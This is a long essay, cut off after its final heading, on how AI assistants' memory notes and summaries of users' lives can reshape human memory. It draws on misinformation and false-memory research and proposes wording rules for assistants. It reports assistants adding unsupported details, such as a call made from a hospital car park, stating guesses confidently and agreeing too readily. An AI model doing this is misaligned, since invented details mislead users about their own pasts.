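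An assistant selects from what people tell it, and they often turn to it because something has gone wrong. Suppose the woman works 200 days a year, 20 of them bad. She asks the assistant for help with work on 16 of the bad days but only 18 of the 180 ordinary ones. Nearly half of the days covered by her work chats are then bad, compared with a tenth of all her working days. The assistant could summarise every chat accurately and still make her job seem worse than it is.

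Photo libraries have different gaps from chat histories, since most people photograph holidays more often than audits. Osler describes how a phone can suggest a loving family by setting years of Christmas photographs to sentimental music, leaving out any angry faces or arguments that nobody photographed. The woman's photo library and her chat history could each give her an accurate but one-sided account of the same year.

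A summary can also turn episodes into a trait. If a user asked for help with three crises at work, the summary might say "You find work overwhelming", which could be false even though all three crises happened. She can check the number of requests against her chats, but the trait is harder to disprove because most people can think of times when they felt overwhelmed. The audit of ChatGPT's memories found notes about users' feelings as well as plain facts, so a system could draw this sort of conclusion from very little evidence.

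Companies have encouraged people to expect such conclusions. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) quotes the head of Microsoft AI, who wrote in 2025 that its assistant Copilot remembers "not just what you said, but who you are". The paper also describes a Google demonstration of a tool for moving memories from another assistant to Gemini. The user pastes in a summary of remarks made over months of chats. If the woman moved "finds work overwhelming" this way, Gemini would have the conclusion without the 34 days of chats behind it.

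### Who gets to say what happened

Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that whoever holds a searchable archive gains authority over the past. They use "memory power asymmetry" to mean an imbalance in which one side of a relationship can record, keep, find and combine their shared history much better than the other. In their examples, an AI system and the company behind it have this advantage. They can choose which episodes to bring up, and in a dispute they can produce a log when the user has only a memory. For example, a financial assistant might remind a user how much they regretted their impulsive purchases last January. The reminder may be useful, but it also lets the assistant tell the story of how the user handles money.

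Dorri and Zwick also defend forgetting. Friends who forget most of their small quarrels find it easier to forgive each other, and to change without having to explain every old remark. Dorri and Zwick expect a moderate amount of AI memory to help people, but too much, such as years of records from every part of life, to make them feel watched and tied to who they used to be. They offer these predictions for others to test and have not tested them on users.

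They treat AI memory as far more complete than it was in the tests with invented users. But users can still treat an incomplete record as authoritative if they don't know it has gaps.

A bigger problem is that the definition covers only the history of the relationship, which here means what the woman and the assistant said to each other. A log records that better than her memory does, but it leaves out most of her year, which she spent doing things she never mentioned. The assistant has good grounds for telling her how often she wrote about work, but little basis for telling her what work was like. The argument applies to her life story only if she trusts the assistant about the second because it is reliable about the first, which is easy to do when the same confident paragraph covers both.

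How much power the archive gives also depends on what other sources she has. Dorri and Zwick draw on a theory in which one person has less power over another who can get the same thing elsewhere. The woman can ask her sister about Portugal or look at her photographs. Someone who lives alone and tells only the assistant about their days has much less to check its version against.

### Otto's notebook

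A different argument would count the archive as part of the user's own mind. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who uses a notebook to write down what he needs to know. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address that someone else would remember. Clark and Chalmers argued that because the notebook serves as his memory, its contents count among his beliefs.

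Osler discusses a modern version of Otto by the philosopher Robert Clowes, in which Otto keeps his favourite places in New York in an app. The company introduces a subscription, and the free version replaces his places with popular tourist sights. Otto doesn't know about the change, so he may mistake the tourist sights for his own favourites. Osler then imagines an Otto who relies on a chatbot to remind him of what he has told it. Unlike a notebook, the chatbot can also ask him questions and interpret what he says.

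Whether the argument extends to a chatbot depends on why Otto's notebook counted as part of his memory. Clark and Chalmers noted that Otto always has it with him, can use it easily and trusts it automatically. He had also accepted everything in it as true at some earlier time, though they were less sure that this was necessary. An assistant's memory could meet the first three conditions. But a system inferred from the woman's chats that she finds work overwhelming, and she never accepted this as true. If the last condition is necessary, the note is the system's inference about her and not part of her memory. If it isn't, she already believed something she had never thought or read, which is hard to accept. The argument is more convincing for notes that keep what a user said.

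Osler sees benefits in such records. Someone in a depressive episode may be unable to imagine feeling better, and a mood tracker could show them that earlier episodes passed after a few weeks. But someone who has been depressed for years, and has kept diaries and mood records throughout, might find it harder to begin thinking of themselves as happy. Both records could be entirely accurate. Whether a record helps depends on if the person needs to hold on to an old story or leave one behind, which is hard for software to detect.

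She has two main, opposing worries about chatbots. People may defer to a chatbot's account of their lives because it seems impartial. But they may also have too much control over that account, because chatbots tend to agree with them. Her example of the second is Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested at Windsor in 2021 when he was planning to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a trained assassin, and his chatbot companion had agreed. He was later found to have psychosis, so his case is weak evidence about most users.

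Which of these happens probably depends on how much of a story the user brings. Someone who arrives convinced that their boss is persecuting them will probably get agreement. Someone who asks an open question, such as what their year was like, leaves more of the story for the assistant to decide. Osler thinks that a chatbot can't narrate events that its user has forgotten. That seems too reassuring now that assistants keep notes, since the woman who asked about Leeds wanted the assistant to do that.

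### One more voice among family and friends

One could reply that people have always built their life stories with others. Osler's sister would agree that Osler is a bossy older sister, but might doubt it if Osler called herself a quiet one. Relatives are selective too, and sometimes unkind, as when they keep bringing up someone's childhood mistakes. The couples in the experiment by Stone and colleagues forgot what their partners left out, so this influence is much older than chatbots.

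The comparison is partly fair, but a sister sees the woman on ordinary days as well as bad ones, and she will also disagree with other people's versions of events. A manager, a sister and an old friend each leave out different things, so one may bring up what another fails to mention. An assistant that the woman consults about everything leaves out the same things each time.

Another defence of records is that they can correct self-serving memory. A man who remembers being patient throughout his divorce might learn otherwise from the angry messages he asked an assistant to tone down, which would show him his own words more exactly than any friend could.

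This works best when he reads the messages themselves. A summary leaves things out, and might include only that he sought advice on difficult conversations. The log also contains only his side of the divorce. If he never told the assistant what he had done to provoke an argument, the log will be as self-serving as his memory but will look more objective. A record can correct someone's memory of what they wrote, but it is much weaker evidence about what they chose not to write.

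An assistant could also collect a more balanced life story by asking the person for it. *StorySage* (Talaei, Hippler and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that interviews people and drafts their autobiographies. Users can skip questions, choose topics for the next session and edit each draft. In early interviews and tests, people wanted to control the story and worried that AI would misrepresent their memories. In a study with 28 people, users were more satisfied with StorySage than with a simpler system. Their satisfaction doesn't show that the autobiographies were balanced, and people who choose the topics may avoid painful ones. But they decide what to leave out, whereas the woman had no say in having her year told through her requests for help.

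### When accuracy isn't the point

People may not want an accurate picture of their past, although all of this assumes they do. In *I'm happy even though it's not real*, twelve people in Australia brought photographs from about one, five and ten years earlier and edited them by typing instructions to an AI tool. Of their 133 requests, 29 were meant to strengthen a mood, 25 to make the story clearer to other people, and only ten to make the picture match what the person remembered.

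One woman remembered a day as unbearably hot, but it looked overcast in the photograph, so she added sunshine. Another edited a photograph to tidy up birthday balloons that had started to fall down. She said they had looked neat when she first opened the door, and she preferred the edited picture even though the tool had misspelled "Birthday". Both edits showed something true about the experience that the original photographs did not.

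People were much less willing to accept changes to faces. On a scale where 3 meant as realistic as the original, pictures with edited faces averaged 2.8, and one participant said it was like looking at another person. The tool often drew faces badly, which may partly explain this. One of the study's four editing tasks asked people to make each photograph better reflect how they had felt, so the study can't show how often people would put feelings first unprompted.

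Eight of the twelve worried that the edits could change their memories. One had swapped hats with a friend on a trip, and the photograph showed her in the friend's hat. She had the tool replace it with her own hat because she thought it would make her look more energetic. She said that if she kept the edited version on her phone, she might one day forget the story about the hats. She was happy with the edited picture for now but thought she might later want the original.

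People who use chatbots to imitate the dead face a similar conflict, with more at stake. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had done this for at least a month, most often to imitate a parent or grandparent. Users decided what to tell the chatbot. One told it warm memories of her grandmother but withheld what she considered private family matters. The chatbots repeated what users had told them, and some users felt those memories grew stronger.

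Other memories seemed to fade. One woman said she would gradually forget her father's stern side, because she didn't want him to become like that. Retrieval-induced forgetting would predict this, but she also wanted to forget, and nobody tested what she could still recall. Her case is the closest here to the December summary, because a chatbot kept returning to part of a real past, although she had chosen which part.

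Many users found comfort in this. One had felt guilty for thinking that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead, and talking to the chatbot felt like being forgiven. "I know it is not real," she said, but it made her feel better. She wasn't using the conversation to find out what her grandmother had thought, so it would be odd to object that it was inaccurate.

But a chatbot that invents replies will sometimes go beyond the memories it was given. The user who had kept family matters private showed her chatbot an old photograph. Speaking as her grandmother, it replied that the day had been windy and that the user had wrapped her own scarf round her grandmother's neck. The user, who had wanted comfort, didn't remember this. She couldn't tell whether she had forgotten it or the chatbot had made it up, and perhaps nobody alive could tell her.

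People may need the same memory for different purposes at different times. The woman could ask her assistant for a cheerful account of her year, and on New Year's Eve that might be exactly what she needs. If she rereads it in February, when she has to give an answer about the job, she may not remember that she asked for the cheerful version.

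## Do warnings, source labels and expressions of doubt protect memory?

If the December summary had a heading saying that the woman had asked for a cheerful version, she would know how to read it in February. The assistant can easily write that label because it knows what she asked for. But it didn't know that the detail about the hospital car park was false when it told her. A safeguard for that reply has to work without anyone knowing which parts are wrong, which rules out some of the methods that do best in the laboratory.

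### Warnings

*How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) pooled 25 papers that tested warnings in misinformation experiments. Just before the memory test, experimenters told some participants that the account they had received contained, or might contain, errors. The table gives averages from experiments that directly compared warned and unwarned people.

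| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about details the account had changed | 51.5% | 63.3% |
| Correct about other details | 74.7% | 71.4% |
| Reported a false detail after receiving it | 42.3% | 28.5% |
| Reported a false detail without having received it | 17.7% | 19.5% |

False details lowered accuracy by about 23 percentage points without a warning and by about eight with one, so roughly a third of the effect remained. The paper also gives a figure of 43%, calculated by dividing one odds ratio by another. The percentage-point figures are easier to interpret because an odds ratio of 1, not 0, means no effect.

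Warned people did slightly worse on the other details, but not significantly. If the warning had simply made them suspicious of everything, they should have done worse on those details than they did.

Results varied a lot between experiments. Warnings worked best in studies where the researchers explained why they had planted false details, which Blank and Launay call enlightenment. No significant misinformation effect remained in those studies, but there were only three of them, and the advantage over other warnings fell just short of significance in a more cautious analysis. Discrediting the source, for example by revealing that the account came from a driver defending herself in court, worked no better than other warnings.

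*Protecting memory from misinformation* (Karanian, Rabb and colleagues, 2020) describes two experiments on warnings, with 81 and 65 people. Participants watched a silent film of a crime, took a memory test, listened to a partly false account and took a second test. Warned people were more accurate about the altered details than unwarned people, by roughly 15 percentage points in the first experiment and 20 in the second. It made no significant difference whether the warning came before or after the account, even though people warned beforehand had the chance to listen more carefully. In the first experiment, warned people also became less confident, even about details that the account had described correctly.

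The second experiment took place in a brain scanner. Warned people showed more activity in a visual area when they answered correctly, and less in an auditory area when the question was about an altered detail. Because the film was silent and the false account was spoken, this suggests that the warning led people to draw more on what they had seen, which fits the source-monitoring account.

A warning can only help people return to a memory they still have. Karanian and colleagues' participants had watched the film recently. After three years, the woman may not remember where she rang from. In that case, a warning could at best lead her to say that she doesn't know, which would still be better than saying she rang from the car park.

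The warning may also have to come soon after the false account. Wulff, Karanian and colleagues (2025), in *Timing of pre-retrieval warnings matters in reducing memory errors*, found that a warning helped when people received it in the same session as the false account, but not when the warning and the final test came 24 hours later. Blank and Launay had found no clear sign that the delay before the test mattered. But they compared different experiments, and participants in the 2025 study had taken an early memory test, which may have strengthened their memory of the false details. If the company behind the woman's assistant wrote to her a month later that some of its notes had been unreliable, I would not count on the letter to undo much of their effect.

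### "AI can make mistakes"

Many chat apps print a general warning about errors under every conversation. Laboratory warnings are usually more specific. Blank and Launay sorted them by how specific they were, from saying that an account might contain errors to naming the false detail, as in one study that told people a woman had not eaten cereal with her breakfast. The more specific warnings did not protect memory significantly better. But only two papers used warnings that named the false detail, so this is weak evidence that vague warnings work just as well.

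Even the vague warnings were about one particular account. In a 1982 study, researchers told people that a paragraph might be inaccurate because the police cadet who wrote it was inexperienced. This warning was more specific than a chat app's notice because it identified a text and gave a reason to doubt it. Even so, the warning helped only when people heard it before reading the paragraph.

The closest match to the notice is in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* (Smołka and Rubínová, 2026). About 300 people imagined being undercover agents and watched four films of similar surveillance missions. They then watched another agent's partly false report of the first mission. Before the memory tests, half read that "People's reports of events can sometimes include mistakes" and that they should rely on their own memory.

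The warning made no significant difference when people recalled the mission in their own words or answered open questions. It helped only on the multiple-choice test, and only with false details that had appeared in none of the films. People chose those details about 25% of the time without the warning and 16% with it. For false details from one of the other missions, the figures were 17% and 16%.

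This matters because much of life is repetitive. The woman probably made a lot of phone calls that spring, and she may well have made some of them from the hospital car park. If she did, and the assistant attaches the car park to the wrong call, the detail will feel familiar because it is true of another call. A general reminder that AI makes mistakes won't help her tell the calls apart.

People become more careful after learning about a specific error. In the experiments by Pereira and colleagues, those who found out which word someone had added to their file were much better at rejecting the next added word. But an assistant that could identify the wrong detail could leave it out. It can sometimes identify details that no message or document supports, and it could warn the user about those.

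### Naming the author or naming the evidence

Telling people that an AI wrote a summary doesn't seem to protect their memory. In Sim and colleagues' experiment with the red car and the road sign, it made no significant difference. The source-monitoring account suggests why. A label naming the author applies to every sentence, so it can lower readers' trust in the whole reply but can't help them tell which details are false. Months later, they may also remember a detail without remembering the label.

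A label that names the evidence would differ from one detail to the next. The assistant could link her father's hospital stay to a message she sent that March, and mark the car park as its own inference. She would then have a reason to ask herself whether she remembered the car park before reading about it, and she might later remember it as the assistant's guess.

This is an inference, because none of the experiments described here put such labels beside individual details, but some of them support the reasoning behind it. Smołka and Rubínová cite several studies in which people had to say whether each detail came from the event, the later account or both, and this usually reduced the misinformation effect. They also describe an experiment by Gerald Echterhoff's group that compared warned and unwarned people. The warned people took longer to answer questions about details from the later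 account, as if they were checking them, and rated their memories of real details as more vivid and visually detailed.

In those studies, though, the researchers made people think about sources. A user can easily ignore a link, or remember the detail and forget the label. The label may also be wrong, if the system has recorded its own guess as something the user said.

### Expressing doubt

The reply about Leeds gave the father's illness, the car park and the relief in the same assured tone. Research on witnesses suggests that tone matters. In *The Confident Co‐witness*, participants watched a film of a robbery and discussed it with a partner who was following a script. The partner sounded either sure or unsure, and gave either correct or misleading details. Participants adopted more details, true and false, from a confident partner than from an unsure one, both in the discussion and when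 they later gave an account alone.

People may go along with someone else's account without being convinced by it. Medical Xpress (2016) reports two experiments by the psychologist Craig Thorley on blame conformity, in which witnesses repeat another witness's accusation against an innocent bystander. The other witness's confidence and people's confidence in themselves both played a part. But those who repeated the accusation were only moderately sure of it, so they seem to have known that they might be wrong. If the woman had private doubts when she told her friend about the car park, her friend would hear the story without them.

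Doubt makes people less likely to accept true details as well as false ones, so it matters which details the assistant hedges. Suppose an assistant gives a user 100 details about her past, ten of them false, and she rejects a third of whatever it hedges. If it hedges everything, she rejects 30 true details and about three false ones. If it hedges only the 20 with the least support, and eight of the ten errors are among them, she rejects four true details and nearly three false ones. These numbers are invented, but they show why a "perhaps" in every sentence is a poor safeguard. It acts as a general warning, which leads the user to reject many true details.

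The witnesses in these experiments were also people. Listeners who hear a person hesitate usually take it as a sign of a weak memory. Users may read an assistant's "I think" the same way, or take it for politeness.

Doubt can get lost as well. The woman once typed "relieved, I suppose", and the note recorded only that she was relieved. She could likewise remember what the assistant told her but forget that it said "probably", particularly if she has since pictured the scene.

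### Asking the user first

An assistant could ask the woman what she remembers before telling her anything. The early interviews in the ChatCharlie study improved people's memory of a film a week later, but nobody gave those participants false details in between.

In 2009 Jason Chan, Ayanna Thomas and John Bulevich reported that people who recalled an event in a memory test straight after watching it were more likely to adopt misleading details from a later account. Psychologists call this retrieval-enhanced suggestibility. It is surprising because practice at remembering usually strengthens a memory.

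Karanian and colleagues describe a likely explanation in two parts. A test question such as "What was the thief carrying?" draws attention to that detail, so people learn the new version better when the account supplies one. The new version then comes to mind more easily at the final test, and people take that ease as a sign that it is right.

The original memory often survives. Everyone in Karanian and colleagues' experiments took the early test, so the results can't show how much harm it did. But a warning still made people more accurate, which shows that they could recover at least some of the original details once they had reason to look for them. Wulff and colleagues' results suggest that this is harder a day later.

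So recalling an event before being given an account of it probably helps if the account is accurate or comes with an immediate warning. It may do harm if the account is false and nothing leads the person to question it. Asking the woman "Where did you ring from?" and then telling her it was the hospital car park would come close to the harmful sequence.

Users can reread their first answers in a chat, which participants in the experiments normally couldn't do. If the woman types "from home, I think" and the assistant then mentions the car park, both versions are on the screen, so she is more likely to notice that they conflict. Whether this advantage outweighs the added suggestibility is unknown. The experiments also tested people soon after the event. If she tries to recall something from three years ago, she may only be guessing, and the system could then save her guess as testimony.

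### Undoing a false memory

If these safeguards fail, it may still be possible to reverse false memories. Aileen Oeberst and her colleagues tested this in 2021, using three interviews to lead participants to believe that their parents had described childhood events such as getting lost or running away. By the third interview, 27% had a false memory with mild suggestion, compared with 56% with strong suggestion, which included guided imagery and pressure to try harder.

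The researchers then used two techniques, neither of which involved telling people which event was false:

- Source sensitisation: they explained that a memory can come from a photograph or a relative's story instead of the person's own experience.
- False memory sensitisation: they explained that people reconstruct their memories, and can come to remember things that never happened.

*Unringing the bell* reports that the rates afterwards were 15% and 23%. Belief was harder to change, and about 60% of the people who had received strong suggestion still accepted that the event had happened. A year later, only about 25% of participants still accepted or remembered it, but by then the researchers had told them the truth, so the two techniques can't explain all of that drop. The University of Portsmouth (2021), where one of the researchers worked, emphasises that the techniques did not damage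 true memories. This makes them attractive for an assistant, which usually can't tell true memories from false ones.

Telling people the truth directly produces different results. At the end of the Irish shopping mall study, the interviewers explained that they had made up the story, and why. The share who said they remembered getting lost fell from 14% to 11% immediately afterwards and 6% three days later. Belief fell from 52% (not counting those who remembered) to 7% immediately afterwards and 8% three days later.

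Belief therefore fell at once, while the memories took longer to fade, and most of those that remained were nonbelieved memories like Piaget's. Richer memories were more likely to last. One participant who still believed the story attributed this to the interviews, saying "we've spent so much time talking about this memory". A user who has discussed the car park with her assistant several times may find that memory similarly hard to give up.

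Misinformation may also continue to affect people's reasoning after it has been corrected. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) describes how people often keep relying on information they accepted and later learned was false, even when they remember the correction well. A detailed warning about this tendency reduced it but did not eliminate it. The woman could accept that she never said she was relieved and still be inclined to turn down the new job.

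Later attempts to teach people about memory errors have had smaller effects than Oeberst's. *Trained but still tricked* (Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments by Spearing's group in which people received false details about a crime and then watched an educational video. In the first experiment, they answered about 64% of the questions on those details correctly, compared with 59% for people who had watched an unrelated video. In the second, the figures were about 62% and 56%.

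Bücken and colleagues' own experiment is more discouraging, and it more closely resembles an assistant telling a user "you told me". Participants, mostly students, read a list of 20 childhood events and ticked those that had happened to them. A week later, the researchers showed each participant five of the events and told them they had ticked all five. But each participant had said that one of the five, such as breaking something valuable in a shop, had not happened. After imagining that event, 18% of the 294 participants reported believing it had happened or remembering it.

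The next day, about half of them watched a video on false memories and practised telling apart things they had seen, heard about and imagined. The others learned about musical instruments and played Tetris. When the researchers asked about the events again, 25.5% of the trained group and 25.2% of the others reported the false event. The training made no difference, and the rate rose in both groups.

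Some of these people may have been right the second time, since anyone ticking through a list of 20 events can overlook one. Most of the false reports were beliefs; only 5% of the trained group and 3% of the others reported a memory. That may be why the training failed. A lesson on how memory goes wrong gives people reason to distrust a mental image or a story from their parents, but much less reason to distrust what looks like a record of their own answer from the week before. It could even make the record seem more reliable by comparison.

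## How should an assistant word what it says about a user's past?

A lesson on false memories did not help people who had seen a false record of their own answers, so users will depend heavily on how an assistant describes its records. When the man who missed his sister's wedding asked when he had last seen his cousins, the assistant replied that he probably saw them at the wedding. Its only evidence was a message in which he said he might go, and it could have answered truthfully by quoting that message.

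### What a single word can do

*Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (Loftus and Palmer, 1974) reports the best-known experiments on wording. In the first, 45 students watched seven short films of car crashes. After each film they described the crash and answered questions, including "About how fast were the cars going when they hit each other?" For some students, another verb replaced "hit". The average estimate was 40.8 mph with "smashed into", 34.0 with "hit" and 31.8 with "contacted".

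The students' estimates were only weakly related to the real speeds. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, and the students' average estimate was 37.7 mph for a crash at 20 mph and 36.1 for one at 40. Someone who can't decide between 30 and 40 may choose based on the question's wording. Loftus and Palmer recognised that this could explain the result without any change in memory.

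Loftus and Palmer therefore showed a film of one crash to another 150 students. They asked 50 of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other, asked another 50 the same question with the verb "hit", and asked the rest nothing about speed. A week later, they asked all the students whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 students in the "smashed" group said they had seen some, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the group not asked about speed. Loftus and Palmer thought the verb had become part of the memory. Some of the 16 may instead have thought of the crash as a bad one and inferred that there must have been glass.

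The effect on speed estimates has not held up well. Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024), in *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, showed 1,204 American adults a nine-second clip of a crash. "Smashed" did not produce significantly higher estimates than "hit", or even than "contacted". The participants thought a friend who said two cars had "smashed into" each other would mean about 60 mph, compared with about 45 for "hit", but they did not apply that difference to a crash they had watched themselves. Several earlier attempts to reproduce the effect had also failed, including Raghunath, Fultz and Sanchez (2021), in *Car Crash Speed Estimates Not Biased by Leading Questions*. Holmes and colleagues did not ask about broken glass a week later, so they did not test that half of the 1974 finding.

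People who wrote longer descriptions of the crash before the speed question were also less affected by the verb. But the researchers had randomly assigned two-thirds of the participants either to describe the crash or to list countries and their capitals, and which task they did made no significant difference. People who wrote more may simply have remembered more, so the finding is not strong evidence that an assistant should get users to write down what they remember first.

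A false premise misleads people more reliably than a strong verb. Loftus (1975) describes an experiment she ran with Guido Zanni in which 100 students watched a film of an accident and answered 22 questions. Six questions asked whether they had seen particular things, three of which were not in the film. Half the students read questions like "Did you see a broken headlight?" and the other half read "Did you see the broken headlight?" The word "the" implies that there was a broken headlight, and students who read it were more likely to say they had seen things that weren't there. In four experiments with 490 people, Loftus also found that people were more likely to report seeing an object if an earlier question had implied it was there.

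This is a form of the misinformation effect, which many experiments have found. In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues recently replicated one of the 1978 experiments online, using a crash staged in the video game Grand Theft Auto.

The assistant may have made this mistake with the woman three years ago, when it asked how she had felt after the call. She had said that she turned the job down, but she hadn't mentioned a call. Because the question was about her feelings, she had little reason to correct that detail, and her answer, "relieved, I suppose", would look in the log as if she had confirmed the call.

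### What investigative interviewers do

People who interview witnesses have to avoid suggesting details, because they can't take one back once the witness has heard it. The NICHD protocol, named after the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development, is a guide to interviewing children who may have been abused. As *Beliefs About Children's Memory and Child Investigative Interviewing Practices* describes it, the interviewer starts with open prompts such as "Tell me what happened" and asks more specific questions only when these bring up nothing new. Even then, the interviewer leaves the child to supply the detail. The National Institute of Justice, for example, prefers "Where were his clothes?" to "Were his clothes on the floor?"

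*A structured forensic interview protocol improves the quality and informativeness* (Lamb, Orbach and colleagues, 2007) reviews the research behind the NICHD interview protocol. The main reason to begin with open prompts is that children tend to be accurate when they recall freely and make more mistakes when they only have to recognise an answer, according to CrimeSolutions' *NICHD Investigative Interview Protocol*, a US Justice Department summary that cites the review for this point.

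In *The NICHD investigative interview protocol*, Brown, Lamb and colleagues (2013) compared open and focused prompts in interviews with 128 children aged five to seven, four to six weeks after an event the researchers had staged. Open prompts brought out more detail than focused ones and did not make the children less accurate. In some of the open prompts, the interviewer repeated the child's own words and asked for more. An assistant can do the same: "You wrote that you turned Leeds down while your dad was ill. What else do you remember about that week?"

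Interviewers also avoid rewarding particular answers. *International perspective on guidelines and policies for child custody* lists "non-contingent support", which means being equally supportive whatever the child says, among the principles that most of these protocols share. Interviewers can still be warm, and a revised version of the NICHD protocol adds emotional support and encouragement throughout the interview, according to *Assessing the Individual Interviewer Rapport-Building and Supportive Techniques of the R-NICHD Protocol*. But the police chatbot that called a witness's attention to detail "commendable" was praising a mistake, and an assistant that says "Exactly, well remembered" without a record to check against may be praising one too.

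The rules for interviewing adults are similar. The Association for the Prevention of Torture's *Principles on Effective Interviewing for Investigations and Information Gathering*, also known as the Méndez Principles, date from May 2021 and mainly concern police interviews with suspects. They warn that leading questions contaminate memory, and recommend asking open questions and letting people recall an event without interruption, as the cognitive interview for witnesses also does. They add that interviewers should never set out to confirm what they already believe, which an assistant might do if it has a note that reads "relieved".

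But a user who asks about the past usually wants the assistant to provide information, whereas an interviewer wants to obtain it. It would be absurd to withhold the woman's own messages from her to protect her memory, since they are the best evidence she is likely to get. The advice not to introduce new details always applies, but the advice to ask before telling applies mainly when a user is trying to remember something.

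### Nine rules

The table lists nine rules for an assistant and the support for each. "Tested" means that experiments with witnesses or other participants support the idea behind the rule. None of the experiments described here tried these wordings on people asking an assistant about their own lives.

| Rule | Support |
|---|---|
| Add no detail that the record lacks | Tested: people take in false details from texts, other people and chatbots |
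| Don't praise or confirm an answer without evidence | Tested: interviewers who confirmed invented answers made false memories more common |
| If the user is trying to remember, ask an open question before giving details | Tested, but it may do harm if false details follow |
| Correct a mistake plainly and fix the stored note | Partly tested: repetition makes false details more persuasive, and the truth quickly lowers belief |
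| Say that there is no record without denying the event | Partly tested: repeated denials led people to leave out real details |
| Say what the record is and when it dates from | Inferred from source monitoring |
| Keep the user's words apart from the assistant's guesses | Inferred from source monitoring |
| Leave a plan as a plan | Inferred from how memory systems rewrite notes |
| If the user disputes a record, show it and leave both versions open | Inferred from the ways in which records and memories go wrong |

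A date can be the most useful part of a reply. If the assistant tells the man that he wrote about the wedding on 12 May, he can see that the message came before the wedding and so can't show that he went. The assistant should also quote the original message if it still has it. Jawaid and colleagues display the source next to the answer in REMORA because they think evidence three taps away is useless in practice.

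An assistant should choose verbs that match what the user did. A log can support "you wrote", "you asked me about" and "you booked". The assistant should use "you told me" only for things the user told it, because people find it hard to dispute what looks like their own earlier statement. "I remember how relieved you were" is worse, since it makes the assistant sound like a witness. The assistant should label a guess in the same sentence, because a general note at the end that some of this may be wrong doesn't show the user which part to check.

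An assistant should also choose its verbs carefully when it mentions a user's plans. If a user said in May that he was thinking of going to York in June, the assistant can later say that he "was thinking of going", which is true whether or not he went. If his connected email account contains a train ticket, the assistant can add that he bought one, but not that he travelled.

Adding no details is probably the hardest rule for a language model to follow, because fluent writing about an event tends to describe the setting. "That must have been a hard call to make, sitting there in the car" is kind, but it could lead the user to picture herself sitting in a car she never mentioned. "That sounds like a hard week" is just as kind and describes only what she has said.

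When a user is trying to remember an event, the assistant can ask, "What do you remember about it?" before it shows any record. It should then supply only details that the record supports, because recalling an event can make people more open to false details introduced straight afterwards. It should also date its note of the user's answer to the day of the conversation. If a user says today that she thinks she rang from home in March 2023, a note reading "rang from home, March 2023" would make her recollection look like a record from the time.

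"I have no record of that" is a weaker claim than "You never told me that", which is weaker than "That didn't happen". The assistant can often support only the first, because its search may have missed the message or the user may have deleted it. OpenAI also says that temporary chats don't create memories, so a ChatGPT user could describe an event in one and later find no trace of it. A longer reply, "I can't find anything about that, but it may have happened without your mentioning it to me", helps keep the user from doubting a true memory because of a gap in the log.

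If a user disputes a record, an assistant that gives in at once shows memory-level sycophancy, while one that insists puts pressure on someone who may be right. The assistant can be firm about what the user typed if it has the message, but it has much less reason to be firm about what the message meant, or about anything the user felt or did away from the keyboard.

### Putting a mistake right

If the assistant discovers that it had no basis for what it told the woman about the hospital car park, it might write: "I told you last week that you rang from the hospital car park. Nothing you wrote supports that, and I shouldn't have said it. If you now picture the car park, the picture may have come from me." This repeats the false detail once, which seems unavoidable if she is to know what to discard. The last sentence is based on Oeberst's technique of explaining that a memory can come from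 someone else's story. Nobody has tested this technique in a chat.

The assistant must also change the note, or it will make the same claim again. *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase* reports two large experiments that compared repeating a false detail with having more people supply it. Repetition made witnesses more suggestible in three of four comparisons, but the number of people who supplied the detail made no difference. If the same is true of assistants, an assistant that mentions the car park every few months could be as persuasive as several relatives who each mention it once.

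An assistant may not be able to correct every record itself. OpenAI warns that changes to ChatGPT's memory can take time to spread, and that the same information may remain in old chats, files or connected apps. An assistant should therefore say "I've corrected my notes" only if it is sure it has, and should tell the user if the old chat is still there.

If the correction overwrote the old note and the woman later changed her mind, nobody could see what the note used to contain. REMORA keeps each correction as a revision, so new answers use the corrected version but the original is still available.

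### The wedding in four versions

The man asked when he last saw his cousins. The first and last rows of the table cover the case in which he went to the wedding and on 15 June typed "Back from York. The cousins never stopped dancing."

| What the assistant has | Poor wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| A good record: his message from 15 June | "You had a wonderful time dancing with your cousins at your sister's wedding." | "The last time you mentioned was your sister's wedding. On 15 June you wrote, 'The cousins never stopped dancing.'" |
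| Only a basis for guessing: his message from 12 May that he might go if work allowed | "You probably saw them at your sister's wedding last June." | "I can't tell. On 12 May you wrote that you might go to your sister's wedding if work allowed, but I have nothing from after that. What happened in the end?" |
| No record | "You haven't seen them for a long time." | "I can't find anything about seeing your cousins. You may have seen them without mentioning it to me." |
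| A disputed record: he says his cousins weren't at the wedding | "You're right, they weren't there", or "They were there. You told me so." | "Your message from 15 June reads, 'The cousins never stopped dancing.' I took that to mean yours, but I could be wrong. Your sister or her photographs could probably settle it." |

The poor reply to the good record sounds much like the user's message but contains two errors. It has him dancing, when he wrote that his cousins danced, and it adds that he had a wonderful time, which he didn't say. He might accept both because they are reasonable guesses about someone at a family wedding. The better reply also includes the words "the last time you mentioned", because he could have had lunch with a cousin in August without mentioning it.

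If the assistant has only the May message, the better reply ends by asking "What happened in the end?", which lets him say that work got in the way or that he went after all. "Did you have to work?" would be quicker to answer, but it suggests a reason. If he says that he stayed at home, the assistant should save that too, so that the unfinished plan doesn't mislead it again.

In the disputed case, the message may have an innocent explanation, since the cousins could have been the groom's. Neither the user nor the assistant is likely to think of that if they are arguing about whose memory is better. If the user had asked about a feeling, such as whether he enjoyed the day, no photograph could settle it, and the assistant would have to leave the question open.

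The reply about Leeds could have been: "On 9 March 2023 you wrote that your father had gone into hospital and that you had turned Leeds down. I asked how you felt after the call, and you typed 'relieved, I suppose'. You hadn't mentioned a call, so the call may have been my assumption." This is less satisfying than the original story, because it has no scene and leaves her with some doubt about the relief. But she learns why she probably turned the job down, which is what she wanted to know, and she can see how little evidence there is for the rest.

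### What the extra words cost

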